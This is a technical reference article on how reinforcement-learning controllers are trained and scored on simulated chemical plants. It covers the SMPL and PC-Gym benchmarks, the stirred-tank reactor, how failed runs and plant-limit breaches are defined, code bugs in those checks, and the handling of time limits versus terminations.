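# When learned controllers break plant limits in simulation: defining, penalising and counting failed runs in industrial process control

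## Learned controllers, plant limits and simulated plants

Industrial process control keeps a running plant, such as a chemical reactor or a fermenter, near the conditions its operators want. A controller reads the plant's instruments, computes a change to a valve, pump or heater, and repeats this every few seconds or minutes. Engineers have usually written the rule that turns readings into changes by hand, or derived it from a model of the plant. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, finds the rule by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the actions that score well. Many early trials go badly, and on a real reactor that can wreck equipment or hurt someone, so most trials take place on simulated plants.

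Many of the numbers below come from two open collections of simulated plants. *SMPL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides five manufacturing processes, and *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) describes four chemical ones.

### The control loop

In a jacketed reactor, a reaction in a tank gives off heat and a jacket of coolant carries the heat away. The temperature in the tank is a measured variable. If the operator wants it at a particular value, that value is its setpoint. The coolant temperature is a manipulated variable, which the controller can change directly. A sensor measures the tank temperature, the controller compares the reading with the setpoint and adjusts the coolant temperature, and the cycle repeats as the tank responds. Disturbances, such as a warmer feed, push the tank temperature away from its setpoint.

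Each quantity also has an allowed range. An action limit bounds something the controller sets, such as the coolant temperature, and code can enforce it by capping any value that is too large. A state limit bounds something the plant produces, such as the tank temperature. This limit is not directly enforceable in code because the tank temperature depends on how the plant responds.

A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller acts on the error, the gap between setpoint and measurement. It adds three terms, which are proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and the error's rate of change. The engineer picks the three weights, and the controller needs no model of the plant. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* that PID dominates the lowest layer of plant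 automation, and that tuning it is hard where a plant is complex or its behaviour drifts. None of the three terms includes a state limit, so a plain PID controller stays inside one only if the setpoint lies well within the range and the tuning avoids large overshoots.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to choose its moves. At every step, a solver starts from the current state, predicts the plant's behaviour over the next several steps, and searches for the sequence of moves that minimises an objective. The controller sends only the first move to the plant, then repeats the search at the next step from the new measurement. In PC-Gym's version, the objective combines the squared distance from the setpoint with the squared change between successive moves, and every predicted step must satisfy the state limits. MPC therefore requires a model and enough computing time to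 run the search. SMPL's atropine plant has 1,694 differential states, so Zhang and colleagues fitted a two-state linear model to its data and gave the controller that instead.

### Reinforcement learning in a plant's terms

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for the same loop. The state is the set of numbers that describes the plant at one moment, the action is the controller's setting for the next step, and the reward is a number that scores the step, for example the negative squared distance from the setpoint. Control engineers often minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign flipped. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps a state to an action. A run (an "episode" in the literature) is one simulated operation of the plant, from a starting state to a failure, a finished batch or the time limit.

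The learner tries to maximise the total reward over the run, so it needs an estimate of what an action will bring later on. That estimate is the value function:

$$Q^{\pi}(x_t,u_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_{t+1}+\gamma\,r_{t+2}+\gamma^{2}\,r_{t+3}+\dots+\gamma^{T-t-1}\,r_{T}\big]$$

Here $x_t$ and $u_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in the run, and $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows step $t$. The formula gives the average total reward from taking action $u_t$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its original value. A second form, $V^{\pi}(x_t)$, depends only on the state.

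Nobody knows these values in advance, so many algorithms learn an approximation, called the critic. After each step, a common method adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next state, then moves the estimate for the previous state toward that sum. Over many updates, the effect of a large penalty in one state therefore spreads back to the estimates for the states that lead to it, as does any error in an estimate.

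The objective by itself contains no plant limits, so the learner is held to a limit only if someone writes it into the reward or imposes it another way. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) still calls hard constraints "a major challenge" in process control.

In online learning, the policy acts on the real or simulated plant while it learns, so its training data include the results of its own mistakes. Offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed record of past operation by human operators or an existing controller, so it cannot test actions missing from that record. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, a paper largely from Siemens, wrote that industrial work usually leans toward the offline setting, which they called batch reinforcement learning.

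Seven algorithms recur in the benchmark results. Five of them (PPO, A3C, IMPALA, DDPG and SAC) are actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside a critic.

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) collects fresh runs with the current policy and clips each update, so that the policy cannot move far at once.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs several copies of the plant in parallel, and each copy sends its updates to a shared policy and critic.
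- IMPALA separates the many processes that collect runs from a central learner. It reweights their data, because the policy that acted is slightly older than the one in training.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns a policy that gives one definite action per state. It explores by adding noise to that action, and it reuses stored steps from earlier runs.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) also reuses stored steps, but its policy is random by design and earns a bonus for staying varied.
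- ARS (augmented random search) has no critic. It nudges the policy's parameters in random directions, compares the resulting scores, and moves toward the better ones.
- MOPO (model-based offline policy optimisation) learns a model of the plant from recorded data and trains a policy inside that model, with a deduction from the reward where the model is unsure.

### The cooled stirred tank

The continuous stirred-tank reactor is a stock example in control teaching, and it is the running example from here on. Substance A flows into a tank, turns into B and gives off heat, while a jacket takes heat out and a pipe drains the mixture. The state has three parts: the concentration of A ($c_A$), the temperature ($T$) and the liquid level ($h$). The controller sets the coolant temperature ($T_c$) and the outflow ($q_{out}$). The documentation of SMPL's *ReactorEnv* gives one balance each for substance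 A, heat and volume. With $V=\pi r^2h$ for the volume of liquid and $w$ for the reaction rate, they are:

$$\frac{dc_A}{dt}=\frac{q_{in}\,(c_{Af}-c_A)}{V}-w$$

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{q_{in}\,(T_f-T)}{V}+\frac{(-\Delta H)\,w}{\rho c_p}+\frac{2U\,(T_c-T)}{r\rho c_p}$$

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=\frac{q_{in}-q_{out}}{\pi r^2}$$

The terms with $q_{in}$ in the first two lines describe the feed, which arrives with concentration $c_{Af}$ and temperature $T_f$. The last term of the second line describes heat transfer with the jacket. Both lines include the reaction rate, $w=k_0 e^{-E/RT}c_A$, in which $T$ must be an absolute temperature. The remaining symbols are constants: the tank's radius $r$, the heat of reaction $\Delta H$, the density $\rho$, the heat capacity $c_p$, the heat-transfer coefficient $U$, and the reaction parameters $k_0$ and $E/R$.

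The exponential makes the tank dangerous because a hotter mixture reacts faster, releases more heat and so becomes hotter still. The jacket removes heat only in proportion to the temperature gap between tank and coolant, while the reaction rate can grow much faster than that. Past a certain point, the reaction releases heat faster than the jacket can remove it, and the temperature climbs until A runs short. The teaching notebook *Exothermic CSTR*, which uses the same kind of reaction and textbook constants, shows the rate constant increasing a thousandfold between 290 and 400 kelvin.

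The reactor's source code, available under the name QuarticGym, contains the normal operating point and the limits.

| Quantity | Set by | Normal value | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of A (kmol/m³) | plant | 0.878 | 0 to 1 |
| Tank temperature (°C) | plant | 51.3 | 0 to 100 |
| Liquid level (m) | plant | 0.659 | 0 to 1 |
| Coolant temperature (°C) | controller | 26.85 | 15 to 35 |
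| Outflow (m³/min) | controller | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 |

The lower state limits are just above zero. A run lasts at most 100 steps of 0.1 minutes, and each state variable starts at a random value within 30% of its normal value, clipped to the limits.

A calculation made for this reference, using the constants in the code, shows roughly how much time a controller has to act. The hottest permitted start is 66.8 °C. From there, with the concentration at 1, the level normal and both actions left at their normal settings, the temperature rises at about 26 °C per minute at first, then faster, and passes 100 °C within about four steps. If the coolant is instead set to 15 °C from the first step, the temperature barely rises before it falls. The controller has a little more time with the level, which takes about a minute, or ten steps, to go from normal to a limit when the outflow is held at either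 end of its range. In all of these cases, every action is within its limits.

Anyone who rebuilds the model should take the constants from the code. SMPL's documentation labels the temperatures as kelvin, but the limits make sense only in degrees Celsius, and the code adds 273.15 inside the exponential. Zhang and colleagues print a heat-transfer coefficient of 50,000, while the code has 54.94.

PC-Gym also has a stirred tank, but it is simpler, so scores from the two reactors are not comparable. PC-Gym's version has no level or outflow, only two states and one action, a coolant temperature that can range from 290 to 302 kelvin according to pc-gym's *Continuously Stirred Tank Reactor* page.

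### The simulated plants

| Benchmark | Plant | Task | Actions | Plant quantities | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPL | Stirred tank | hold concentration and level | 2 | 3 | 100 |
| SMPL | Atropine (a drug), continuous flow | more product, less waste | 4 | 39 | 60 |
| SMPL | Penicillin fermentation | highest yield per batch | 6 | 9 | 1,150 |
| SMPL | Monoclonal antibodies | recover the most antibody | 9 | 1,970 | 200 |
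| SMPL | Beer fermentation | finish as soon as possible | 1 | 8 | 200 |
| PC-Gym | Stirred tank | follow a concentration setpoint | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| PC-Gym | Five-stage extraction column | follow a concentration setpoint | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| PC-Gym | Potassium sulfate crystalliser | reach a target crystal size and spread | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| PC-Gym | Four connected water tanks | hold the two lower levels | 2 | 4 | 60 |

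The SMPL rows show the number of quantities the controller observes and the maximum run length, while the PC-Gym rows show the number of model states.

Both packages follow the Gym interface, a widely used standard for reinforcement-learning software. One command resets the plant to a starting state. Another takes an action, advances the simulation by one step, and returns the new observation, the reward and whether the run is over. An algorithm written for that interface can train on any of the nine plants with little extra code.

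SMPL and PC-Gym differ in what they provide besides the simulated plants. SMPL provides recorded runs for offline learning: 125,000 from the stirred tank, 10,000 from the atropine plant and 1,000 from the antibody plant, all under MPC, plus 1,000 penicillin batches from an automated search over operating recipes. It also marks runs that break its limits as failed. PC-Gym lets the user define disturbances and state limits, and reports at each step whether a limit is violated. For comparison, it supplies an MPC controller with a perfect model that includes future disturbances. Bloor and colleagues rightly treat that controller's performance as an upper bound, since no controller on a real plant has that information.

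Neither collection covers every kind of plant operation. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) found that recent process-control benchmarks left out product grade transitions, in which a plant switches from one specification to another, and added a polymerisation reactor to cover them. *ChemWorld* (2026), a newer environment for simulated chemistry experiments, still lists PC-Gym among its closest predecessors.

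### Why simulation, and why these plants are hard

The usual argument for simulation is that it avoids risk. Hein and colleagues note that nobody knows beforehand how a particular learning algorithm will behave, and that experiments on complex industrial systems are costly. Simulation also saves time. Zhang and colleagues trained each online algorithm for 2 million steps. On a real stirred tank with steps of 0.1 minutes, that would take about 139 days of uninterrupted operation (calculated for this reference), and the algorithm would mostly make mistakes early on.

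Algorithms that do well in video games or on simulated robots may not do as well in process control, partly because of delays. When acid flows into a vessel, the pH may not respond for minutes or even hours. By then the controller has taken many more actions, any of which might seem to have caused the change. The Siemens benchmark deliberately includes such a delay by showing the learner a noisy blend of the operating costs from five to nine steps earlier.

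The same pH can also change too suddenly, swinging widely after a very small change in the acid's concentration, as happens in a titration. The position of a robot's arm does not jump like that, and the picture on a game screen usually doesn't either. A factory also can't pause while the computer calculates its next action, as a game can.

Many equations in simulated plants are fitted to measurements and hold only near the conditions in which those were taken. In SMPL's antibody plant, for example, the formula for the cells' maximum death rate, $-0.0045\,T+0.1682$ with $T$ in degrees Celsius, comes from data at 33 and 37 °C, and Zhang and colleagues state that it is valid only between those temperatures. Above about 37.4 °C (calculated for this reference), the formula gives a negative death rate, which would mean that dead cells come back to life.

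A learning algorithm does not automatically avoid regions where the simulator is unreliable, and it may well find high rewards there. Zhang and colleagues observed that their algorithms tended to exploit the simulators, and that the simulations easily broke or reached undefined states when a learner explored outside the reliable range. They therefore argue for keeping actions and states within a fairly small range. So a limit in these benchmarks can represent a danger in the real plant, the edge of the model's reliable range, or both.

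## Deciding what counts as a failed run

A plant limit affects training and scoring only if the software checks it at every step. Zhang and colleagues count a run as failed if the simulator reports an error, or if an action or a state leaves its allowed range. SMPL's shared code gives all three events the same flag and the same penalty, although they have different causes and need different fixes.

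### The three triggers

An environment error occurs when the computation fails, for example because a solver stops, a number overflows or a formula divides by zero. An extreme action can cause one, but so can a bug in the simulator. An action outside its range is a fault in the controller's output, and the software can detect it before simulating the action. A state outside its range results from the plant's response, sometimes to actions the controller took many steps earlier.

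If most failures are environment errors, it makes sense to check the simulator before the learning algorithm. If most are out-of-range actions, capping them with one line of code may be enough. Only breaches of state limits are good evidence about whether the policy can run the plant.

The same physical event, such as a controller draining the stirred tank, can be recorded under either of two triggers. If the controller holds the outflow at its maximum, the level falls by about 0.066 m per step (calculated for this reference) and passes through zero partway through a step. Two of the three balance equations divide by the liquid volume, so the solver may stop at that point, which is an environment error, or it may continue and return a negative level, which breaches a state limit.

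It's worth recording more than whether a run failed. At each step, SMPL's base class returns three flags for whether the run is over, whether it reached the time limit and whether an error occurred. A more useful record would add the trigger, the quantity involved, its raw value and the step number.

### SMPL's test in order

The test is in a base class, a shared template that each plant's code inherits and can partly replace. Leaving aside the time limit, the template works as follows.

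1. It converts the action to engineering units, such as degrees Celsius, and runs the simulator inside a block that catches any exception. If the simulator raises one, the code marks the run as failed and sets every plant quantity to its lower limit.
2. It tests whether the state and the action lie within their ranges, and whether either contains an infinity or a "not a number" value (NaN), which is what a computer returns for an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero.
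3. It tests whether the step's reward is NaN or equals `error_reward`, the failure penalty.
4. If the run is still going, it raises any reward below `error_reward` to exactly that value, then repeats the tests on the reward.
5. If any of these tests has flagged an error, it replaces the step's reward with `error_reward`.
6. It clips the state to the limits, rescales it if the user has asked for that, and passes it to the controller.

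Step 1 uses Python's `except Exception`, which catches a misspelled variable name as well as a numerical failure. SMPL's atropine plant wraps its whole step this way, including the reward calculation, and prints no message. A user who makes a mistake in a custom reward function would see every run fail and might spend days looking for the fault in the algorithm. The base-class template leaves the reward empty after an exception, and the NaN test in step 3 can't handle an empty value, so the handler itself would crash. Anyone who builds a new plant from the template should set the reward explicitly in that branch.

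Other plants handle errors differently. QuarticGym's reactor, from the package that preceded SMPL, turns every warning into an exception. This catches overflows that would otherwise go unnoticed, but a harmless warning from a newer library version could also end a run. SMPL's beer plant has no exception handler, so an exception stops the training program. If the solver stops early with only a warning, it returns whatever values it had reached. SMPL's antibody module defines a limit of 30 seconds of computing time per step, after which it is meant to raise a timeout error. Under such a limit, a run can fail just because the computer is slow.

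Steps 3 and 4 use the reward as a signal of failure, which goes wrong when an ordinary reward is very low. QuarticGym's reactor shows how. Its reward takes each quantity's squared distance from normal, divides it by the squared distance at the start of the run, and averages the three results with a minus sign:

$$r=-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{(x_i-x_i^{*})^2}{\max\big((x_{i,0}-x_i^{*})^2,\;10^{-8}\big)}$$

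Here $x_i$ is the current value, $x_i^{*}$ the normal value and $x_{i,0}$ the starting value. If a run starts very close to normal in one quantity, the divisor for that quantity is tiny. For example, if a tank starts 0.1 °C from its normal temperature and later drifts to 5.5 °C from normal, at about 57 °C, the temperature term alone brings the reward to about −1,008. The code raises that to −1,000. Because this equals the failure penalty, the code ends the run as failed, although the temperature is 43 °C below the limit. About one random start in 150 is that close to normal in temperature, according to a calculation made for this reference.

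A start exactly at the normal operating point is worse, because a 1 °C change in the coolant then changes the tank temperature by about 0.2 °C in one step, which is enough to fail the run. Such a start is plausible because the package can generate a grid of evenly spaced starts, which includes this point whenever each quantity has an odd number of values. A separate failure flag would avoid the problem whatever the size of the penalty.

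The clipping in step 6 changes the observations that the controller and the user receive. If the tank reaches 140 °C, the observation is 100. SMPL's evaluation function stores and plots these clipped values, so a plot of a runaway reactor goes flat at the limit and does not show whether the breach was one degree or forty. Clipping also replaces infinity with the limit, but NumPy's clip function leaves NaN unchanged, so NaN reaches the learning algorithm in the run's last observation. Many algorithms multiply the estimate for the next state by zero when a run has ended, but zero times NaN is still NaN, and a single NaN can corrupt a network's weights. It is safer to return the last valid state and store the raw one separately.

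### A default setting that fails good runs

SMPL rescales every action and state to between −1 and 1 by default, because neural networks train more easily when their inputs and outputs are of similar size. In the beer plant, the controller sets a fermentation temperature between 9 and 16 °C, and an output of 0 stands for 12.5 °C. The code converts the 0 to 12.5 before it runs the simulation. It then tests 12.5 against the stored range, which in this mode is −1 to 1, so a valid temperature falls outside the range.

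The test rejects any action or state value above 1, and every allowed temperature is higher than that, so every allowed action fails. The state also fails, because the brew starts with around 130 grams of sugar per litre. Judging from the code, every beer run in the default mode ends at its first step with a reward of −200. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 1.07 for PPO on this plant, which can't have come from that set-up. They presumably used the unscaled mode or another version of the code.

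The fault takes a different form in each plant:

| Plant | Action test in default mode | State test in default mode |
|---|---|---|
| Beer | fails every allowed action | fails from the first step |
| Atropine | passes every allowed action, and many others | fails from the first step |
| Antibodies | depends on scaled limits in separate files | uses the plant's own limits, so unaffected |

In the atropine plant, the actions are deviations from normal flows, none larger than 0.013, so they fall between −1 and 1, but so would deviations dozens of times too large. The state falls outside this range because it includes the E-factor, the mass of waste per mass of product, which is about 13. The stirred tank probably has the same fault as the beer plant, since SMPL's documentation lists no range tests specific to the tank, but the documentation alone isn't enough to confirm this.

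SMPL's rewrite seems to have introduced the error. QuarticGym's base class compares states directly with limits in engineering units and doesn't test actions. The direct comparison is still in SMPL's file, commented out.

Until someone restores it, users can create the environment with `normalize=False` and do the rescaling in separate code. Switching the setting off later, as SMPL's evaluation function does if necessary, isn't enough because the ranges stored when the environment was created stay at −1 to 1. A quick check for any benchmark is to reset the plant, take one step with the normal action, and see whether the run is already over.

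### What a limit stands for

Correct code still leaves the question of what it means to cross the line. The stirred tank's limits, as SMPL's documentation gives them, are a mixed group:

| Limit | Can allowed actions lead to a breach? | What a breach would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration, 0 to 1 kmol/m³ | no | a numerical error |
| Tank temperature, lower end, 0 °C | no | a numerical error |
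| Tank temperature, upper end, 100 °C | yes | the reaction is running away |
| Level, lower end, 0 m | yes | the tank is empty |
| Level, upper end, 1 m | yes | the tank overflows |
| Coolant temperature, 15 to 35 °C | set by the controller | a request outside the range |
| Outflow, 0.05 to 0.2 m³/min | set by the controller | a request outside the range |

The second column is inferred from the balance equations. The feed has a concentration of 1 and the reaction only uses up substance A, so the concentration in the tank can't exceed 1. The tank also can't run out of A while feed keeps arriving, and it can't cool below the coolant, which is never colder than 15 °C. That leaves three state limits that a controller can break without first breaking an action limit. A claim that a policy "kept all three state variables within range" therefore means less than it seems to, because the concentration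 could hardly have left its range.

The overflow and the runaway endanger the plant, and the description of `error_reward` in SMPL's code gives tank overflow as its example of "something really bad". Other limits concern the product. A beer batch counts as finished only when less than 0.5 g/L of sugar remains, the alcohol is above 50 g/L and the yeast has nearly stopped changing. A batch that does not meet these conditions by the deadline receives the same −200 as a breach, even though it poses no danger to the plant. An operator probably would not want to treat the two failures alike, and if a benchmark combines them in one count, readers cannot tell which kind a controller is prone to.

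A limit may also mark the edge of the range in which the model is valid. SMPL's antibody plant is the clearest case, because its cell equations hold only between 33 and 37 °C. At 39 °C the real cells might die or just grow more slowly, and the simulator can't predict which. After such a breach, the rest of the run is meaningless. A large penalty is still sensible because it will teach the policy to stay within the range, but nobody should report the avoided breaches as cultures saved from dying.

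Limits taken from recorded operation raise a similar problem. Comments in the atropine code label most of its action and state limits "from dataset" and the rest "by convention". With absolute flows, the code lets the first flow vary only between 0.4075 and 0.408 by default, or between 0.3 and 0.5 under a relaxed setting. Zhang and colleagues print a range of 0 to 5 for the atropine actions, which is 10,000 times as wide as the default. The default range presumably reflects where earlier controllers happened to operate, so it is a poor guide to what the equipment can withstand. The penicillin plant's limits include values such as 13.717274 and 47.898834, which look more like the extremes of a data set than like alarm settings. A policy that fails under such limits may have reached a dangerous operating point, or one that is better than those in the data.

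Plants usually have separate limits for normal operation and for shutdown. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that Downs and Vogel of Eastman Chemical modelled on a real process and published in 1993, has both.

| Quantity | Normal operating range | Automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | up to 2,895 kPa | above 3,000 kPa |
| Reactor temperature | up to 150 °C | above 175 °C |
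| Reactor level | 11.8 to 21.3 m³ | below 2 or above 24 m³ |
| Separator level | 3.3 to 9.0 m³ | below 1 or above 12 m³ |
| Stripper base level | 3.5 to 6.6 m³ | below 1 or above 8 m³ |

A reactor at 160 °C is outside its normal range, and the controller should bring it back, but the plant keeps running. At 176 °C, the plant trips. SMPL has only one threshold per limit, so it must either fail runs that a real plant would survive or ignore every excursion that doesn't cause a trip.

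The *Constraint Monitor* in gym_electric_motor, a package of simulated electric drives, can represent states between safe operation and the end of a run. It gives each constraint a violation degree from 0 to 1. The state is safe at 0, the reward falls gradually between 0 and 1, and the run ends at 1. For a hard constraint, the degree jumps straight from 0 to 1. If the degree instead rose linearly between the two Tennessee Eastman temperature limits, 160 °C would score 0.4.

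When several constraints are active, the monitor takes either the largest degree or one minus the product of the remaining margins, $1-\prod_i(1-v_i)$, where $v_i$ is the degree of constraint $i$. Two constraints at 0.5 give 0.5 by the first rule and 0.75 by the second, so the second treats a plant with two partial violations as closer to failure. For a chemical plant, alarm and trip settings would supply the end points, and the package's main lesson, that the definition of a violation can be coded separately from the reward, would still apply.

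### Capping an action or rejecting it

If a controller commands a real valve to open to 110%, the valve opens to 100% and the plant keeps running. SMPL's base class instead fails the run. The atropine code has a setting that, according to a comment, rejects oversized actions and ends the run immediately, but neither the step code nor the reward function uses it. The ordinary range test rejects these actions, so turning the setting off changes nothing.

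By contrast, QuarticGym's reactor neither checks nor caps the action. A requested coolant temperature of −50 °C enters the equations unchanged, and the simulated jacket cools the tank better than any real one could. The same policy could therefore fail immediately under SMPL's rule, do well under QuarticGym's, and perform somewhere in between on a plant with real valves.

Capping usually matches the equipment's behaviour most closely, but rejection is better at exposing mistakes. A user who believed the kelvin label in SMPL's documentation might send the reactor a coolant setting of 300. With capping, the simulator would apply 35 °C at every step, and the user would see a badly overheated tank and no error message. With rejection, the first step would fail and the cause would be obvious.

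A reasonable compromise is to clip commands that are slightly out of range, count how often that happens, and reject only NaN, infinities and values so far out of range that they suggest a units error. The count matters because a policy that constantly outputs commands beyond the valve's range is poorly trained, even if no run fails. Some algorithms produce such commands far more often than others, so the choice between clipping and rejecting them also affects how the algorithms rank.

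### Breaches that the test misses or invents

With exact limits, rounding errors can cause false failures. A concentration can't be negative, but a solver may return a value such as −0.000000001 when the true value is close to zero. The atropine code treats negative concentrations in its starting states as numerical errors and replaces them with a tiny positive number, but its range test has a lower limit of exactly zero for many quantities of the same kind. The antibody plant allows a margin of 5% above its upper limits but none below its lower ones. A small tolerance on both sides, far smaller than any instrument could measure, would be better.

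The antibody plant's checks also miss a lot, because they apply range limits to only the first 19 of its 1,970 state variables, which describe the bioreactor and a small buffer tank. The other 1,951 describe the purification stage and are checked only for NaN and infinity. This may be sensible, since few people could justify a limit for each of them, but a run with no violation could still have unrealistic values in most of its state variables.

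Most of these simulators test the state only at the end of each step. In the beer plant, a step lasts about an hour. The solver computes around 100 points in that time, but the code tests only the last, so it misses any peak that rises above a limit and falls back within the hour. Testing all 100 points would add almost no computation.

Checking limits only at the sample times can miss a violation of some quantities. In the stirred tank, the controller holds the outflow constant during a step, so the level moves in a straight line and can't leave its range and return between two samples. The tank temperature could do so, because the reaction may speed up and then slow down as it runs short of A. For quantities like temperature, the benchmark should test the solver's intermediate points or use shorter steps.

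The definition of a failed run must also specify how long a breach has to last to count. In SMPL's code, the developers left the comment "check for how long?" beside the range test, which currently needs only one out-of-range sample. One sample is enough for an overflow, but it may not be for a noisy temperature reading. A rule such as three consecutive samples above the limit would ignore isolated spikes, but it would also delay the response to a real breach. That delay is a serious drawback in the stirred tank, where a runaway can pass the limit within about four steps.

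None of these tests limits how fast an action may change. Zhang and colleagues leave such limits out of SMPL, so a controller can switch the stirred tank's coolant between 15 and 35 °C every six seconds for the whole run without failing. A real cooling system couldn't change temperature that fast, and rapid switching of the outflow would wear out the valve. A policy that keeps the simulated tank in range this way therefore counts as successful, even though it would fail the same test on the plant.

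Capping each move at the largest change the equipment can make in one step fixes this. If the coolant temperature could change by at most 2 °C per step, going from one end of its range to the other would take ten steps, or a minute. The state then has to include the previous action, because the same request leads to different coolant temperatures depending on the previous temperature.

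## Ending the run at a breach or letting it continue

When the software detects a breach, it can end the run, let it continue with a deduction from the reward, or, if the breach was only a command outside its allowed range, limit the command to that range and continue. SMPL always ends the run, while PC-Gym lets the user choose. The choice determines which states the learner encounters and whether failing can bring it more reward than continuing.

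### Matching the response to the limit

If crossing a limit would shut down the real plant, ending the simulated run there is realistic. The Tennessee Eastman reactor shuts down above 175 °C, so a controller never has to act at 180 °C. But if runs always ended at 150 °C, the top of the normal range, the learner would have no data on how to bring the temperature back into that range.

Runs should also end when the simulation leaves the model's valid range, as they do in SMPL's antibody plant, because a learner shouldn't train on meaningless output.

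Ending runs also saves computing time. In the stirred tank, a runaway from the hottest start passes 100 °C within about four steps. If the run continues, the other 96 steps simulate a reactor that has already run away. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) add in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* that a learner need not practise what comes after a violation, since an ideal policy never commits one. That is reasonable for a trip, but less so for an alarm limit, because a disturbance may push the plant past an alarm limit whatever the controller does.

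When a breach ends the run, the learner visits fewer kinds of states, a problem that Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. In their two-dimensional navigation test, an agent moving at random covered a much smaller area when touching lava ended the run than when it could walk through the lava. Starting some runs close to the limit should help. The stirred tank's hottest start is 66.8 °C, so the learner reaches the 33 degrees below the limit only when its own mistakes heat the tank that far. A larger value of `initial_state_deviation_ratio`, the SMPL setting that controls the spread of starting states, would cover more of that range.

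Only actions can be capped, since a state depends on how the plant responds. Bloor and colleagues suggest clipping the policy's output or passing it through a hyperbolic tangent, which keeps it within a fixed range.

### Failures and time limits

Many runs end only because they reach the time limit. A learning algorithm needs to handle these runs differently from failures, but a lot of published code handles both the same way.

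The difference lies in the target toward which the critic moves each estimate. If the plant carries on to a new state $x'$, the target includes the discounted estimate for $x'$, which the literature calls bootstrapping. If the plant has failed, nothing follows and the target is the reward alone. One formula covers both:

$$y = r+\gamma\,(1-d)\,\hat V(x')$$

Here $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate, and $d$ is 1 if nothing follows and 0 otherwise. At a time limit, $d$ should usually be 0, because a continuous reactor keeps running after the simulation stops at 100 steps.

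Suppose the tank sits in a steady state with a reward of $r=-1$ per step, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the plant runs indefinitely, the value of that state satisfies $V=-1+0.99\,V$, which gives $V=-100$. At the time limit, a target that includes the value of the next state is $-1+0.99\times(-100)=-100$, the same as at every other step. Treating the time limit as a true end leaves that value out and gives a target of −1.

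The learner doesn't receive the elapsed time as an input, so it averages these conflicting targets. In runs of 100 steps, only one update in 100 has the wrong target, but the other 99 use $\hat V(x')$, which carries the error. The estimate settles at about −50, half the correct value (calculated for this reference).

The same mistake can hide slow failures. If a controller holds the stirred tank's outflow 4% below the inflow, the level rises from its normal 0.66 m to about 0.92 m at step 100, and the tank would overflow about 29 steps later (calculated for this reference). If $d=1$ at the time limit, the critic learns to expect little further reward or penalty from a level of 0.92 m. With $d=0$, it uses its estimate for that level, which includes the overflow if other runs have reached it.

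*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) tested the correction on simulated robots. One test trained Hopper, a one-legged robot, with PPO in runs of a few hundred steps. When training counted the rewards expected after the time limit, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps and clearly outperformed one trained with standard PPO. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant gains, particularly for two robots that often reach the time limit.

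The correction matters for algorithms that reuse stored steps, such as DDPG and SAC. As a policy improves, its runs reach the time limit more often and from different states, so old records of where runs ended become misleading. Pardo and colleagues showed this with a table-based learner in a grid world with a limit of 200 steps. When the learner treated time limits as true ends, storing more past steps slowed learning badly. Once it included the reward expected beyond the time limit, the number of stored steps made almost no difference.

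Some time limits are part of the process itself. If a penicillin batch always ends after 1,150 steps, nothing follows the last step, so $d=1$ is correct there. The controller then needs the remaining time as an input, because the same state is worth less near the end. Adding this input improved PPO on several of the 19 robot tasks that Pardo and colleagues tried. With it, the simulated robot Hopper also learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance because the run ended before the fall could count against it. On a plant that keeps running, the equivalent would be a controller that neglects the reactor as the simulated shift ends.

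### Recording the two endings

Gym, the interface that SMPL uses, originally returned a single flag, `done`, for any ending. Its maintained successor, Gymnasium, returns separate flags for termination and truncation. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* defines termination as reaching an end that belongs to the task, such as success or failure, and truncation as stopping for a reason outside it, usually a time limit. Only termination sets $d=1$. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, reports in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* that only one of Google's top four results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled this correctly (DQN is a widely taught learning algorithm). It adds that printed pseudocode often omits the distinction. The pseudocode in Sun and colleagues omits it, and so counts future rewards even after a violation has ended the run.

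Gymnasium allows truncation when an agent goes out of bounds, so a user might reasonably record a breach of a plant limit as a truncation. The learning target would then include the critic's estimate for a state beyond the limit, where the learner has no data because every run stops as soon as it crosses the limit. Recording the breach as a termination, with a penalty, is safer.

Of the three flags in SMPL, `terminal` is true for both endings and doubles as `done`. The other two, `timeout` and `error_occurred`, are both true if a run fails on its last permitted step. For a continuous plant, a user can recover the distinction like this:

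```
terminated = done and (info["error_occurred"] or not info["timeout"])
truncated  = info["timeout"] and not info["error_occurred"]
```

A batch that finishes successfully on the last permitted step is wrongly recorded as truncated, so a batch plant needs a separate completion flag. For a plant with a real time limit, `terminated = done` is correct, provided the observations include the time.

Changing the learning code may not be enough. According to Gymnasium's *Gym Migration Guide*, software for the old interface looks for a time limit under the key `TimeLimit.truncated`. SMPL uses the key `timeout` instead, so a library that looks for the old key treats every time limit as a true end. Unless Zhang and colleagues corrected for this in their training code, the SMPL scores of the algorithms with critics include the error.

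SMPL's offline data list terminals and timeouts separately, but the class that converts the data for d3rlpy, an offline-learning library, passes on only the terminals. Every recorded run that reached the time limit is therefore treated as if no further rewards could follow. Users should build the data set themselves and mark those endings as timeouts, except where the last reward equals the failure penalty.

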